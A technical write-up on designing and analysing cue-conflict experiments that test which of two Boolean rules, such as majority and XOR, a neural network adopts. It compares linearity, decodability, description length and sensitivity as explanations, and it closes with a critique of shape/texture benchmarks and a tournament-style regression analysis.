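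Description length makes no firm prediction for this pair, because majority is 6.7 bits shorter in the code above but XOR has the shorter formula in all 358 languages that Carcassi and Szymanik tested. Changing the first cue to the majority of nine named bits out of the fifteen removes the ambiguity. Naming the nine takes 12.3 bits of code, which makes XOR shorter in the code as well. XOR still has the shorter formula, because joining nine bits takes at least eight operators and XOR never needs more than seven. The nine-bit majority has an average sensitivity of 2.46, still above XOR's. Majority is then simpler by linearity, while XOR is simpler by both sensitivity and description length.

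No threshold rule on fifteen bits has a higher average sensitivity than majority's 3.14, so the linear cue in a pair cannot be more sensitive than that. If we write bits and outputs as +1 and −1, and swap the two symbols for any bit with a negative weight, every weight becomes positive and no sensitivity changes. Raising a bit from −1 to +1 can then never lower the output. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) shows that the average sensitivity of such a rule equals its average margin, which is the number of bits that agree with the output minus the number that disagree. Majority maximises this margin because its output always matches the larger group of bits. Any other threshold rule sometimes matches the smaller group, and the margin on those inputs is negative.

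### Description length against sensitivity

An experimenter can separate these two measures by pairing a short but sensitive rule with a long but stable one. The parity of six specified bits could serve as the first. Specifying which six of the fifteen bits to use takes 12.3 bits, since there are 5,005 possible choices, and the rule's sensitivity is 6 on every input.

The rule for the second role is a random table of outputs for the 32 combinations of five chosen input bits, with sixteen 1s and sixteen 0s. Specifying the input bits takes 11.6 bits of description and specifying one of the 601,080,390 balanced tables takes 29.2, for a total of about 40.7. Two different entries in a balanced table have different outputs with probability 16/31. Each entry has five neighbours, so the expected average sensitivity is 5 × 16/31, or about 2.6. The table is therefore simpler than parity by sensitivity,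 although its description is 28 bits longer.

The first of these rankings holds only in a description language with an operator for parity or XOR. Written as an OR of ANDs, six-bit parity needs 32 terms, one for each input with an odd number of ones, while the table needs at most 16. If description length were scored in that form, the table would be both shorter and less sensitive than parity, and the pair would not separate the two measures. The single-cue controls test whether a network can learn six-bit parity at all.

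Single bits also usually carry some information about the output in a random balanced table. A weighted sum of the five bits explains on average 5/31, or 16 per cent, of the table's variance, but none of the variance for parity. If the network adopted the table, the reason might be this linear signal and not the table's low sensitivity.

The remedy is to use only tables in which no single bit is informative, meaning that each of the five bits is 1 in exactly eight of the sixteen combinations with output 1. Cryptographers call such rules 1-resilient. Rasoolzadeh's *Classification of All t-Resilient Boolean Functions with t + 4 Variables* defines a rule as 1-resilient if it is balanced and fixing any one bit leaves the outputs balanced.

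The restriction makes the table cheaper to describe, because there are fewer to choose from. Canfield, Greenhill and colleagues (2009), in *Asymptotic enumeration of correlation-immune boolean functions*, prove a formula for the number of such rules. It has a simple interpretation. In a random balanced table, the chance that a given bit is evenly split among the sixteen 1s is

C(16,8)² / C(32,16) = 0.276.

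Treating the five bits as independent gives a fraction of 0.276⁵, or about 0.0016, which is roughly 955,000 of the 601 million tables. The exact number is 807,980. Specifying one of them takes 19.6 bits. Adding the choice of five bits brings the total to about 31.2 bits, down from 40.7, but the description of parity is still 19 bits shorter.

About one balanced table in 744 passes the test, so a computer can find one almost instantly by drawing tables at random. Random drawing also avoids giving the "long" rule a hidden short description, which a tidier construction would do. That construction, due to Siegenthaler and described by Rasoolzadeh, joins two smaller tables whose single-bit signals cancel. In one version, the experimenter uses any balanced table on four bits when the fifth bit is 0, and the same table with all four input bits inverted when the fifth bit is 1. Any link between one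 of the four bits and the output is then reversed in the second half. For a given choice of fifth bit, this yields only 12,870 tables, so someone who knows the construction can specify one with 13.7 bits instead of 19.6.

Some tables that pass are still unsuitable. Rasoolzadeh sorts the 1-resilient rules on five bits into 256 classes, treating two rules as the same if reordering bits, inverting bits or inverting the output turns one into the other. In 58 of these classes, each rule is a four-bit rule XORed with the remaining bit. Flipping that bit always flips the output, so these rules are partly parities, and the experimenter should discard them.

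Removing the linear signal raises the table's expected average sensitivity from 2.6 to a little under 3, still about half of parity's 6. It also makes the two cues equal on linear regression, but the accuracy of the best linear classifier, which is 65.6 per cent for six-bit parity, may still differ. The experimenter can test all 94,572 threshold rules on five bits against each candidate table and drop the table if any rule's accuracy is well above 65.6 per cent.

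A different pair holds linearity equal by making both cues perfectly linear. The first cue is majority, and the second is a threshold rule whose weights come from a bell curve centred on zero. A bit changes the output of the second rule only if its weight is larger than the net total of all the others. Averaged over the choice of weights, this gives an average sensitivity of

15 × (2/π) × arctan(1/√14) = 2.49,

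against 3.14 for majority. Majority is far cheaper to describe, at 0 bits against about 161. This pair has two weaknesses. The gap in sensitivity is small, and maximum sensitivity can reverse it, because many light bits can narrowly outvote a few heavy ones and leave nearly every light bit decisive. The 161 bits also exaggerate what a learner needs. Many of them settle near-ties, so a rule with coarsely rounded weights has a much shorter description and gives the same answer on most strings.

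### Changing decodability without changing the rule

Decodability depends on the network as well as the rule, so an experimenter can change it without changing the cues. To do this, the experimenter pretrains the network so that one cue becomes easy to read from its activations.

With majority and XOR, for example, the experimenter trains one copy of the network to compute XOR on inputs where the two cues are uncorrelated, and a second to compute majority. The experimenter then uses linear probes to confirm that XOR is easier to read from the first copy and majority from the second, gives both copies a fresh output layer, trains them on the same diagonal set and compares which cue each adopts. Both arms use the same rules and inputs, so linearity, formula length and sensitivity are the same in each. If each copy adopts the cue it was pretrained on, none of those three measures can explain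 the difference.

Pretraining changes more than the cue's decodability. It also shortens the cue's prequential code and may strengthen the activations that carry the cue. The most direct version trains the network on the cue's own labels, so the network already computes the cue and the new output layer only has to read it out. A milder version trains the network to compute several rules on the block at once, including the cue.

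Scrambling the input bits is another way to make one cue harder to decode, but it can also change the cue's sensitivity, which is measured on the bits the network receives. Suppose the cue is the first bit of a block, and the experimenter replaces that bit with the XOR of the first three. To recover the original bit, the network must XOR the new bit with the second and third, so the cue is now a three-bit parity. Its sensitivity rises from 1 to 3, the accuracy of the best linear classifier falls from 100 per cent to 75, and the description length needed to name its bits rises from 3.9 to 8.8.

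A more thorough scramble that randomly permutes all 32,768 strings is no better, because it turns every balanced cue on the block into a random balanced table with an average sensitivity of about 7.5, and any difference between cues disappears. The only recodings that preserve every rule's sensitivity are reordering the bits and inverting some of them. Neither makes a cue harder to decode on average for a fully connected network with random starting weights and bits written as +1 and −1.

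### Which combinations are impossible

The limits on these pairs follow from a way of writing any rule as a polynomial. With bits and outputs as +1 and −1, the parity of a set of bits is their product, and every rule is a unique weighted sum of such products:

f(x) = sum over all sets S of c(S) × (product of the bits in S).

The weights c(S) are the rule's Fourier coefficients. For a rule that outputs only +1 and −1, their squares add up to 1. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* shows that

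average sensitivity = sum over all sets S of |S| × c(S)²,

where |S| is the number of bits in S. The reason is that inverting bit i changes the sign of exactly those products that contain i. The probability that this changes the output is the sum of c(S)² over the sets containing i. Adding up these probabilities for all the bits counts each set once for every bit in it.

Average sensitivity is in effect the average degree of a rule's terms, weighted by their squared coefficients. For example, the majority of three bits is ½(a + b + c − abc). The three single bits have a total squared weight of ¾ and the triple has ¼, so the average sensitivity is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5.

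A rule's average sensitivity is a weighted average of values whose maximum is its degree, so it can't exceed the degree. For example, no rule of degree 2 can have an average sensitivity of 5. High degree with low average sensitivity is common, however. Majority of fifteen bits has degree 15 but an average sensitivity of only 3.14. The parity of four named bits scores 4 on both measures, so it is simpler than majority by degree but more complex by average sensitivity.

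A balanced rule has no Fourier weight on the empty set, so its average sensitivity is at least 1. Only a rule that copies or inverts a single bit reaches this minimum. Such a rule is also perfectly linear, has degree 1 and takes only 3.9 bits to name. No balanced rule is less sensitive, more linear or lower in degree, so a one-bit cue is little use in a dissociating pair unless the experimenter wants to make the cue hard to decode.

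A balanced rule with no linear signal has all of its weight on sets of two or more bits, so its average sensitivity is at least 2, which is the value for XOR of two bits. A linear threshold rule on fifteen bits has an average sensitivity of at most 3.14. A linear cue can therefore be more sensitive than a cue with no linear signal by at most 1.14. Majority against XOR reaches this limit, so a wider gap between such cues requires a longer block.

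An experimenter who can accept some linear signal can widen the gap in average sensitivity slightly by using the selector rule, "copy the second bit if the first is 1, and otherwise copy the third". The selector has an average sensitivity of 1.5, which makes the gap with majority 1.64. But a linear classifier gets 87.5 per cent of the selector's answers right, so the contrast in linearity is weaker.

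Maximum sensitivity obeys a different limit. Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, proved that for every rule

degree ≤ (maximum sensitivity)².

This settled a question that had been open for about thirty years. Gotsman and Linial had already shown it was equivalent to a statement about the n-dimensional cube, whose corners are the strings of n bits and whose edges join strings that differ in one bit. The statement is that any set of more than half the corners includes a corner with at least √n neighbours in the set.

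Huang's short proof of that statement gives each edge of the cube a plus or minus sign so that the square of the resulting matrix is n times the identity. Half of the matrix's eigenvalues are then √n and half are −√n. Keeping more than half of the corners means deleting fewer than half of the rows and columns, so the remaining matrix has an eigenvalue of at least √n. No eigenvalue of that matrix can exceed the largest number of remaining neighbours that any remaining corner has, so some corner must have at least √n of them.

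A rule with a maximum sensitivity of 2 therefore has a degree of at most 4. The rule "(a or b) and (c or d)" reaches this limit. Three-bit parity scores 3 on both measures, so the rule is simpler than parity by maximum sensitivity but more complex by degree. The rule's outputs are slightly unbalanced, with a 1 on nine of sixteen inputs. In the other direction, *Smooth Boolean functions are easy* (Gopalan, Nisan and colleagues, 2015) cites an older result that maximum sensitivity is at most four times the square of the degree.

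Huang's inequality, by which a rule's degree is at most the square of its maximum sensitivity, fails if average sensitivity replaces the maximum. The majority rule on fifteen bits has degree 15, but its average sensitivity is 3.14, whose square is 9.9. An experimenter who scores cues by average sensitivity therefore can't use the theorem to rule out a pair of rules.

### Whether insensitive rules have short descriptions

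*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* states that functions with low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity, but that the converse is not always true. If the first claim held without qualification, no cue could have both low sensitivity and a long description. The claim does hold for maximum sensitivity, in the sense that a low maximum puts an upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity.

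Gopalan and colleagues prove that a rule with maximum sensitivity s is determined by its outputs on the strings with at most 2s ones. If a string has 2s + 1 ones, changing any single 1 to a 0 gives a string whose output is already known. The original string's output must match the majority of these 2s + 1 known outputs, because otherwise at least s + 1 single-bit changes would flip it, which exceeds the maximum of s. The same step then gives the outputs for strings with 2s + 2 ones, and so on up to the string of all ones.

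To describe the rule, it is enough to list those first outputs. For fifteen bits the list has these lengths:

| Maximum sensitivity | Outputs that determine the rule | Share of the full table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1,941 | 6% |
| 3 | 9,949 | 30% |
| 4 | 22,819 | 70% |
| 8 | 32,768 | 100% |

These limits are upper bounds, and most rules have much shorter descriptions. Two-bit XOR has a limit of 1,941 bits but takes only 6.7 bits to specify. For majority, which has a maximum sensitivity of 8, the theorem gives no saving. The five-bit tables have a maximum sensitivity of at most 5 and take about 31 bits to specify, well below their limits.

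The constraint is tighter on long strings. Simon showed, in a result Gopalan and colleagues also cite, that a rule with maximum sensitivity s depends on at most s × 4ˢ bits. A rule with s = 2 therefore depends on at most 32 bits, even if the string has a million. A complete description needs only the positions of those bits and a table of the rule's output for each combination of their values, so for a fixed s its length grows with the logarithm of the string's length.

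Low average sensitivity gives no such guarantee. For example, a rule that copies one named bit has an average sensitivity of 1. We can reverse its output on 328 of the 32,768 strings (1 per cent), chosen at random with half from each output so that the rule stays balanced. Each reversal adds at most 26/32,768 to the average sensitivity, which rises to no more than 1.26. This is lower than the average sensitivity of two-bit XOR, but listing the exceptions takes about 2,640 bits.

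This rule would make a poor cue, because a network that learned only the named bit would be right 99 per cent of the time. Rules with low average sensitivity have this problem in general, since a theorem by Friedgut implies that such a rule on many bits agrees on most inputs with a rule that uses only a few of them. The approximation can have a short description even if the exact rule doesn't. A network that appeared to adopt the cue might therefore have learned only the short approximation, and the two rules differ on too few test inputs to show which one it learned.

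The converse fails because a rule with a short description can depend on every bit. The parity of the whole block needs no further description once the language has a word for parity, yet it has the highest possible average and maximum sensitivity for a rule on fifteen bits. Each bit added to the block raises parity's sensitivity by one, while the description grows only by the bits needed to state the new length.

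## Building the training set and reading which cue was adopted

In the majority and XOR experiment, each input is a string of thirty bits. The majority cue uses the first fifteen. The XOR cue uses two specific bits among the other fifteen, and neither cue uses the remaining thirteen. The experimenter draws strings at random, keeps those on which the two cues agree, and labels each with the answer the cues share. These strings form the diagonal training set, and the strings on which the cues disagree form the off-diagonal test set.

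The experimenter can keep the half of the strings on which the cues disagree by flipping the first named bit in each. This reverses XOR and leaves majority unchanged, so the cues then agree. Each string on which the cues agree can arise in exactly two ways, so all such strings stay equally likely. Flipping the same bit in any of them makes the cues disagree, which gives pairs of test inputs that differ in a single bit.

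### Why the scores still hold on the diagonal

The scores for majority and XOR assumed that every setting of a block was equally likely. Keeping only the strings on which the cues agree could have changed that, but it doesn't, because both cues are balanced. Take any setting a of the majority block. XOR matches majority's answer on half of the strings that contain a, so

P(a | cues agree) = P(a) × P(XOR = majority(a)) / P(cues agree) = P(a) × ½ / ½ = P(a).

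The same argument applies to the XOR block. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, prove this for any two balanced rules on separate blocks. They also show that the label's correlation with any product of bits from one block is the same as if that block's cue alone had set the label. Each bit in the majority block therefore keeps its correlation of 0.21 with the label, and no single bit in the XOR block is correlated with it.

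If one cue is unbalanced, the distribution of inputs in the other cue's block changes. Suppose XOR competes with the AND of two bits, which is 1 on a quarter of strings. The diagonal set then contains three strings labelled 0 for every string labelled 1, so XOR's two bits are equal three-quarters of the time. The best linear classifier now matches XOR on 87.5 per cent of inputs, up from 75, although the rule is the same. Sampling equal numbers of each label makes the inputs in XOR's block uniform again, but it makes those in AND's block non-uniform and raises AND's average sensitivity from 1 to 1.33.

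Shared bits cause a similar problem. Suppose XOR's two bits lie inside the majority block. Two 0s make a majority of 0s more likely, and their XOR is also 0, so the diagonal set keeps 71 per cent of the strings with 00 in those positions but only 29 per cent of those with 11. The rule "output 1 if either bit is 1" then matches XOR on 85 per cent of the training strings. The off-diagonal test also becomes harder to build, because flipping a shared bit can change both cues.

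### What to match between the cues

In the diagonal design, the two cues are equally predictive because both give the right label on every training string. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, one cue always gives the label and the other agrees with it on, say, 90 per cent of examples. Even at 99 per cent, their networks eventually learned the fully reliable cue, because training penalised reliance on the other cue in the remaining examples. A diagonal set contains no examples on which the cues disagree. To study imperfect cues of equal predictivity, an experimenter can reverse a fixed share of the labels at random, which makes both cues wrong on the same strings.

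Signal size, the magnitude of the numbers that carry a cue, can by itself determine which cue a network adopts. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built inputs from two hidden features, each multiplied by its own scaling factor. When both features predicted the label 90 per cent of the time, networks preferred the one with the larger factor. If that factor was large enough, they preferred the feature even when it was less predictive than the other. Both blocks should therefore use the same two values, such as +1 and −1.

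In images, the number of pixels a feature covers also matters. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) trained an image network on pairs of features drawn from three shapes, three textures and four colours. The network preferred features that covered more pixels, and the preference reversed when they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features. After controlling for size, they found no strong preference for shape, texture or colour.

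Majority and XOR can't be fully matched in this way. Their blocks are the same length, but majority uses fifteen bits and XOR uses two. Cutting majority to three bits lowers its average sensitivity to 1.5, below XOR's 2, so the pair no longer separates linearity from sensitivity. Replacing each XOR bit with the majority vote of seven bits would bring XOR up to fourteen bits, but it would also raise XOR's average sensitivity to 4.4, above majority's 3.14, which creates the same problem. If networks adopt majority, the reason may be that more of the input carries it, and only other pairs can rule this out.

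### Swaps and single-cue controls

Some architectures treat early and late positions differently, so majority should occupy the first block in half of the runs and the second block in the other half. The experimenter should also draw a new pair of named bits for each run, since neighbouring bits may be easier for a network to combine than distant ones.

The correlation between the cues also needs reversing. In half the runs, a majority of 1s goes with an XOR of 1, and in the other half it goes with an XOR of 0. The reversal makes no difference on average to a fully connected network with random starting weights and bits coded as +1 and −1, because inverting one named bit turns one version into the other. A transformer lacks this symmetry because it represents a 1 the same way at every position. In some published experiments, reversing the correlation changed which cue the model adopted.

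The single-cue control for XOR checks that the network can learn XOR in the time available. It keeps the thirty-bit input, but XOR alone sets the label and the majority block is random. Qiu and colleagues use a baseline of this kind. Shah and colleagues instead removed the simpler cue from the input, and their networks then reached 100 per cent accuracy on the synthetic cues they had ignored. In their image version, each input joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4 per cent accuracy.

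Randomising a block is a better control than deleting it when finding the relevant bits is part of the difficulty. Thirty bits contain 435 pairs but fifteen contain only 105, so a network might learn XOR when given only the block that contains it and still fail on the full string.

### Seeds, stopping rule and training-set size

The control also shows how long to run the conflict experiment. Suppose the network learns majority in 2,000 steps and XOR in 20,000. If training on the diagonal stops as soon as accuracy is high, it will stop near step 2,000, before the network could have learned XOR even without competition. The conflict run should last at least as long as the slower control, with the adopted cue recorded throughout.

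Even then, the network may never learn XOR, because once it can predict the labels from majority, the loss is close to zero and little error remains to correct. The experiment can't distinguish a preference for majority from the effect of learning it first unless the experimenter also varies how quickly the network can learn each cue.

Wolff and Wolff used five random seeds, Scimeca and colleagues used ten, and Qiu and colleagues used thirty in some experiments. If all ten seeds adopt majority, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all possible seeds that would do so reaches down to 69 per cent, and if all thirty do, it reaches down to 88 per cent. The results for individual seeds matter as much as the average, because five networks that follow majority and five that follow XOR have the same average as ten networks that each split their answers evenly.

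If the training set is small, the network can fit the labels without learning either cue. A linear rule on thirty bits can fit roughly sixty random labels, and a large network can memorise far more. The experimenter can repeat the experiment with, for example, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 strings, and then with fresh strings at every training step, which makes memorisation useless. The amount of data can also affect which cue the network adopts for reasons other than memorisation.

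### Four ways to read adoption

Let M and X be the answers of majority and XOR on an input, coded as +1 and −1, and let ŷ be the network's answer in the same code. If the network gives label 1 a probability of p, its log-odds are z = ln(p / (1 − p)). The main readouts are then:

- Off-diagonal accuracy: the share of off-diagonal inputs on which ŷ = M.
- Log-odds for majority: the mean of M × z over off-diagonal inputs.
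- Alignment: |mean of ŷ × M| − |mean of ŷ × X| over all four cells of the grid, minus the same difference for an optimal classifier.
- Shuffling loss: the drop in accuracy on diagonal test inputs when each input receives one of its blocks from another input chosen at random.

The table applies them to five invented networks, all perfect on the diagonal. The first has log-odds of 8M, so it uses only majority. The second has log-odds of 5M + 3X, and the third has 2d + 4X, where d is the number of 1s minus the number of 0s in the majority block. The fourth has log-odds of 8 if either cue is 1 and −8 otherwise. The fifth ignores both cues and follows a thirty-first bit, which the experimenter's code added as padding after the two blocks. The code accidentally set this bit equal to the label on all diagonal data, but the bit is random in the tests on off-diagonal inputs and on the whole grid.

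| Network | Follows majority off the diagonal | Log-odds for majority | Alignment with majority, XOR | Points lost by shuffling majority, XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority only | 100% | 8 | 1, 0 | 50, 0 |
| Mostly majority | 100% | 2 | 1, 0 | 50, 0 |
| Bit count plus XOR | 61% | 2.3 | 0.61, 0.39 | 30, 20 |
| Either cue | 50% | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 25, 25 |
| Padding bit | 50% | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Off-diagonal accuracy is the easiest to interpret, but published versions use different scales. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) subtracts 0.5, so zero means no preference. Scimeca and colleagues average accuracy over the whole grid, including the diagonal. On their scale, a network that splits its off-diagonal answers evenly between two binary cues scores 75 per cent on both, and a network that follows only one cue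 scores 100 per cent on that cue and 50 per cent on the other.

Subtracting the optimal classifier's alignment difference matters when the cues differ in predictivity. Suppose majority is right on 95 per cent of training labels and XOR on 90 per cent, with independent errors. The optimal classifier follows majority whenever they conflict, so its alignment difference is 1. A network that follows majority in 60 per cent of conflicts has a difference of 0.2 and a final score of −0.8. It follows majority more often than XOR, but relies on XOR more than the data justify. A noiseless diagonal set has no single optimal classifier, since every rule that fits the training data is equally good, so the natural value to subtract is zero. Hermann and colleagues' published formula multiplies the difference by two, which is right for predictions coded as 0 and 1 but not for +1 and −1.

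### Networks that blend the cues or use a third one

Only the log-odds separate the first two networks in the table. XOR never changes the second network's answer, but it does change the size of its log-odds, which average 5 + 3 = 8 on the diagonal and 5 − 3 = 2 off it. The experimenter can recover both weights from these two averages. The diagonal average is needed because log-odds tend to grow during training, so an off-diagonal value of 2 could reflect a strong preference early in training or a weak one later. Shah and colleagues checked for this kind of blend by comparing the network's raw outputs before and after shuffling. Shuffling the complex cues left the outputs essentially unchanged, which is stronger evidence that the networks did not use those cues than unchanged accuracy would be.

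The third network follows XOR whenever the majority block splits eight to seven, which happens on 39 per cent of strings, and majority the rest of the time. Its overall figure of 61 per cent for majority looks like a mild preference, but that figure depends on how many close votes the test contains. Plotting adoption against the size of the majority would show that the split determines which cue the network follows.

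Reporting the two off-diagonal cells separately reveals a network that answers 1 if either cue is 1. Dasgupta and colleagues test on only one cell, but their design offers another way to detect such a network: adding a third cell to the training set. In the majority and XOR experiment, this could be the strings with a majority of 1s and an XOR of 0, labelled 1. Majority and "either cue is 1" both fit the resulting training set but disagree on the remaining cell. Dasgupta and colleagues compare accuracy in this condition with accuracy when the irrelevant cue has only one value in training, and find that standard networks tend to keep using both cues even when one is enough.

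A network that relies on a third cue can look like an even blend of the two intended cues. The last two networks in the table have the same off-diagonal accuracy, log-odds and difference in alignment, but their separate alignments and shuffling losses differ. An experimenter should therefore report both alignments and both shuffling losses. Shuffling distinguishes the networks here because the third cue, the padding bit, lies outside both blocks. If the third cue were another property of the majority block, shuffling that block would destroy it too, and the loss would be counted as adoption of majority.

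Scimeca and colleagues encountered this ambiguity in photographs of faces, where age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label. Their networks classified the images perfectly when the three cues agreed, but no single cue accounted for that accuracy, so the researchers suspected an unlabelled fourth cue. A network that combined the three known cues by voting would have produced a similar result. The two explanations are hard to separate because nobody can change the age of a face without changing anything else.

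All of these readouts measure what the network uses to answer, but it may also represent a cue that it doesn't use. To check for this, Qiu and colleagues run a linear probe on the trained network's last hidden layer, using data where the two cues are uncorrelated. If a network scores zero on XOR adoption but high on this probe, it has learned XOR without using it to answer.

### The critique of the shape and texture benchmark

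The most widely used cue-conflict test for image networks has several of these problems. Geirhos and colleagues built it with a style-transfer program, which repaints an image of one object in the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A network's shape bias is

shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that the images don't present two clean, equally visible cues. Outlines remain visible in some of the textures, and nothing controls how strongly each cue appears. People identified the shape in 78 per cent of the images but the texture in only 42 per cent. Wolff and Wolff had already shown that changing the images alone could raise a single trained network's measured shape bias from 21 to 89 per cent. They masked the texture around the object and shrank the image.

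Because shape bias is a ratio, a network that gets 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80 and 20 per cent right. The benchmark also excludes answers outside its sixteen categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", and only "cat" is on the list, the benchmark records "cat". When standard convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, they identified only 4 per cent of the shapes and 21 per cent of the textures.

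Kim and colleagues found that conclusions from the benchmark were unstable. Higher accuracy on ordinary images went with more texture bias among networks that shared an architecture but differed in training, and with more shape bias among networks that shared a training method but differed in architecture. Measured shape bias also rose clearly after training against tiny pixel perturbations, but did not rise significantly after training designed to encourage the use of shape. The latter comparison included only three networks trained to use shape, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

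Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows the cues in separate images. The shape images are white outlines on black, and the texture images are rearranged patches from inside an object. People identified 99 per cent of the shapes and 87 per cent of the textures. The score for each cue is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the correct label's position among all the labels the network can give, so a correct first choice scores 1 and a correct second choice scores ½. Reporting the two scores separately shows whether a network is good at both cues or poor at both, which the old ratio hides.

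REFINED-BIAS, however, works like a single-cue control. Because no image contains both cues, it measures how well a network can use each one, but not which it adopts when they conflict. The shape images come from ten categories, such as clocks and hourglasses, and the texture images from ten others, such as strawberries, so the comparison mixes differences between cues with differences between objects. Kim and colleagues also justify the benchmark partly by its agreement with their expectations about what each training method should do, and those expectations could be wrong.

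*Position*, a 2026 paper on texture bias, uses simple, tightly controlled stimuli to compare cue-conflict images with images that suppress one cue. When texture and global shape conflicted, standard convolutional networks still favored texture, "even when shape information is explicitly available". Being able to use a cue therefore doesn't mean a network will adopt it, so single-cue scores can supplement an off-diagonal test but not replace it.

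## Choosing a set of pairs and analysing the results

One pair can show that a measure predicted the wrong cue, but more than one measure usually survives the result. Telling the survivors apart takes further pairs with different prediction patterns. The eight possible patterns are of three kinds:

- all four favour the same cue, so the result can't separate them (one pattern)
- three favour one cue and one favours the other (four patterns)
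- two favour each cue (three patterns).

A three-to-one pair may eliminate only one measure. An even split eliminates two whichever cue the network adopts.

### Identifying a single measure with two pairs

Suppose that exactly one measure governs the choice and that networks always adopt the cue it favours. Two even splits are then enough to identify it. Pair A sets linearity and decodability against description length and sensitivity. Pair B sets linearity and description length against decodability and sensitivity. Whatever the results, only one measure is right both times:

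| | Pair B: network adopts the linear, short cue | Pair B: network adopts the decodable, less sensitive cue |
|---|---|---|
| Pair A: network adopts the linear, decodable cue | Linearity | Decodability |
| Pair A: network adopts the short, less sensitive cue | Description length | Sensitivity |

Both pairs can be built from rules on fifteen-bit blocks. Pair A can compare the majority of nine specified bits with the XOR of two bits. Majority is simpler when measured by linearity, while XOR is simpler when measured by description length or sensitivity. Majority is probably easier to decode from an untrained network because it is a linear function of the input, but the experimenter needs a probe to confirm this.

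Pair B can consist of the majority of the whole block and a random balanced truth table on five named bits, in a network pretrained to make the table easier to decode. Majority is linear and takes 0 bits to specify, while the table takes 40.7. The table has the lower average sensitivity, at about 2.6 compared with 3.14 for majority. Majority's shorter description assumes a language with a majority operator. If the experimenter writes both rules as an OR of ANDs, the table has the shorter description.

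### What goes wrong with noise and mixtures

If networks adopt the favoured cue in 80 per cent of runs, running each pair once identifies the right measure 64 per cent of the time. The other 36 per cent of the time, it identifies a wrong measure, and the result looks just as convincing because every cell of the table contains a measure. Running each pair with eleven seeds and taking the more common result raises the success rate to about 98 per cent.

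Running more seeds can't remove noise that comes from the rules themselves. For example, networks might adopt nine-bit majority over XOR because it involves more of the input, a difference that none of the four measures captures. Every seed would then produce the same misleading result.

A mixture of causes is harder to detect. Suppose each measure adds a fixed amount to the strength of the cue it favours: 3 for linearity, 5 for decodability, 5 for description length and 2 for sensitivity. In pair A, the cue favoured by linearity and decodability beats the cue favoured by description length and sensitivity by 8 to 7. In pair B, the cue favoured by linearity and description length beats the cue favoured by decodability and sensitivity, also by 8 to 7. Only linearity favours the winning cue in both pairs, so the table gives it as the only cause, although decodability and description length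 each add more to a cue's strength.

The remaining even split, linearity and sensitivity against decodability and description length, reveals this mistake. If linearity alone determined the choice, its cue would win this pair too, but it loses by 5 to 10. Only four of the eight possible sets of results for the three pairs fit a single measure.

Passing this check still doesn't show that linearity acts alone. If linearity contributes 4 and each of the other three measures contributes 1, the linear cue wins all three pairs by 5 to 2. The three wins show only that linearity counts for more than any other single measure. To show that it outweighs the other three combined, the experimenter needs a pair in which linearity favours one cue and the other three measures all favour the other cue.

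Psychologists have met the same problem in experiments on how people and animals learn associations. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* used simulated data, so the true model was known. With simple hand-made designs, the analysis often attributed data from a complex model to a simpler one, sometimes so often that accuracy fell below chance. This happened because both models fitted the data about equally well and the statistical criterion penalised complexity.

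Fixed amounts are unrealistic because the gap in sensitivity in pair A, 2 against 2.46, probably matters less than a gap of 2 against 15. A prediction pattern shows only which number is lower, so using the sizes of the differences requires a larger experiment and a regression.

### Strength scores from many contests

The larger design treats cues as players in a tournament. The experimenter trains networks on many pairs drawn from a library of cues and then gives each cue a strength, s, that best accounts for its wins and losses. In the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model for paired contests, the chance that a network adopts cue i over cue j is

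1 / (1 + e^−(s(i) − s(j))).

Two equally strong cues each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. The stronger cue's chance rises to 73 per cent when the gap in strength is 1, 88 per cent when it is 2, and 95 per cent when it is 3. Elo ratings, used in chess, follow the same formula on a scale where a gap of 1 is about 174 points. They usually change after each contest, so they depend on the order of the contests. When all the contests are finished, it is better to fit all the strengths at once.

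Twenty cues make 190 pairs, or 1,900 training runs with ten seeds per pair. The experimenter can skip many pairs, as long as some chain of contests connects every cue to every other. A cue that wins all its contests has no finite best-fitting strength, so the fit needs a small penalty on extreme values. Contests should count only if the network learned both cues in the single-cue controls. Researchers have run such contests among 37 features of text.

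The next step is to regress the strengths on the four scores:

s(i) = constant + b₁ × linearity(i) + b₂ × decodability(i) + b₃ × length(i) + b₄ × sensitivity(i) + e(i).

The coefficients b₁ to b₄ estimate how much each measure matters when the other three stay the same, and e(i) is the part of cue i's strength that the measures don't explain. Extra seeds make the strengths more precise but don't change e(i), so the sample size for this regression is closer to the number of cues than to the number of runs. Twenty cues are few for estimating four effects. Using the same 1,900 runs to cover sixty cues, each in about 63 contests, would usually give better estimates of the four effects.

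The model assumes that a cue has the same strength whichever cue it is paired with. If networks adopt majority over XOR, XOR over a random table, and the table over majority, no set of strengths can fit the results. The experimenter can test the assumption by fitting the strengths to some of the pairs and checking how well they predict the outcomes of the rest.

### Correlated measures

Regression can separate the measures only if the library does. Suppose two measures have a correlation of r across the cues. The variance of each estimated effect is then larger than it would be with uncorrelated measures by a factor of

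1 / (1 − r²).

When two measures have a correlation of r = 0.95, the variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − r²), is 1 / 0.0975, or about ten. For example, an experiment might have 40 cues, two standardised measures with a true effect of 0.5 each, and unexplained variation with a standard deviation of 1. If the measures are uncorrelated, each effect has a standard error of 0.16, so an estimate near 0.5 is clearly different from zero. If their correlation is 0.95, the standard error is 0.51 and the same estimate could easily be due to chance.

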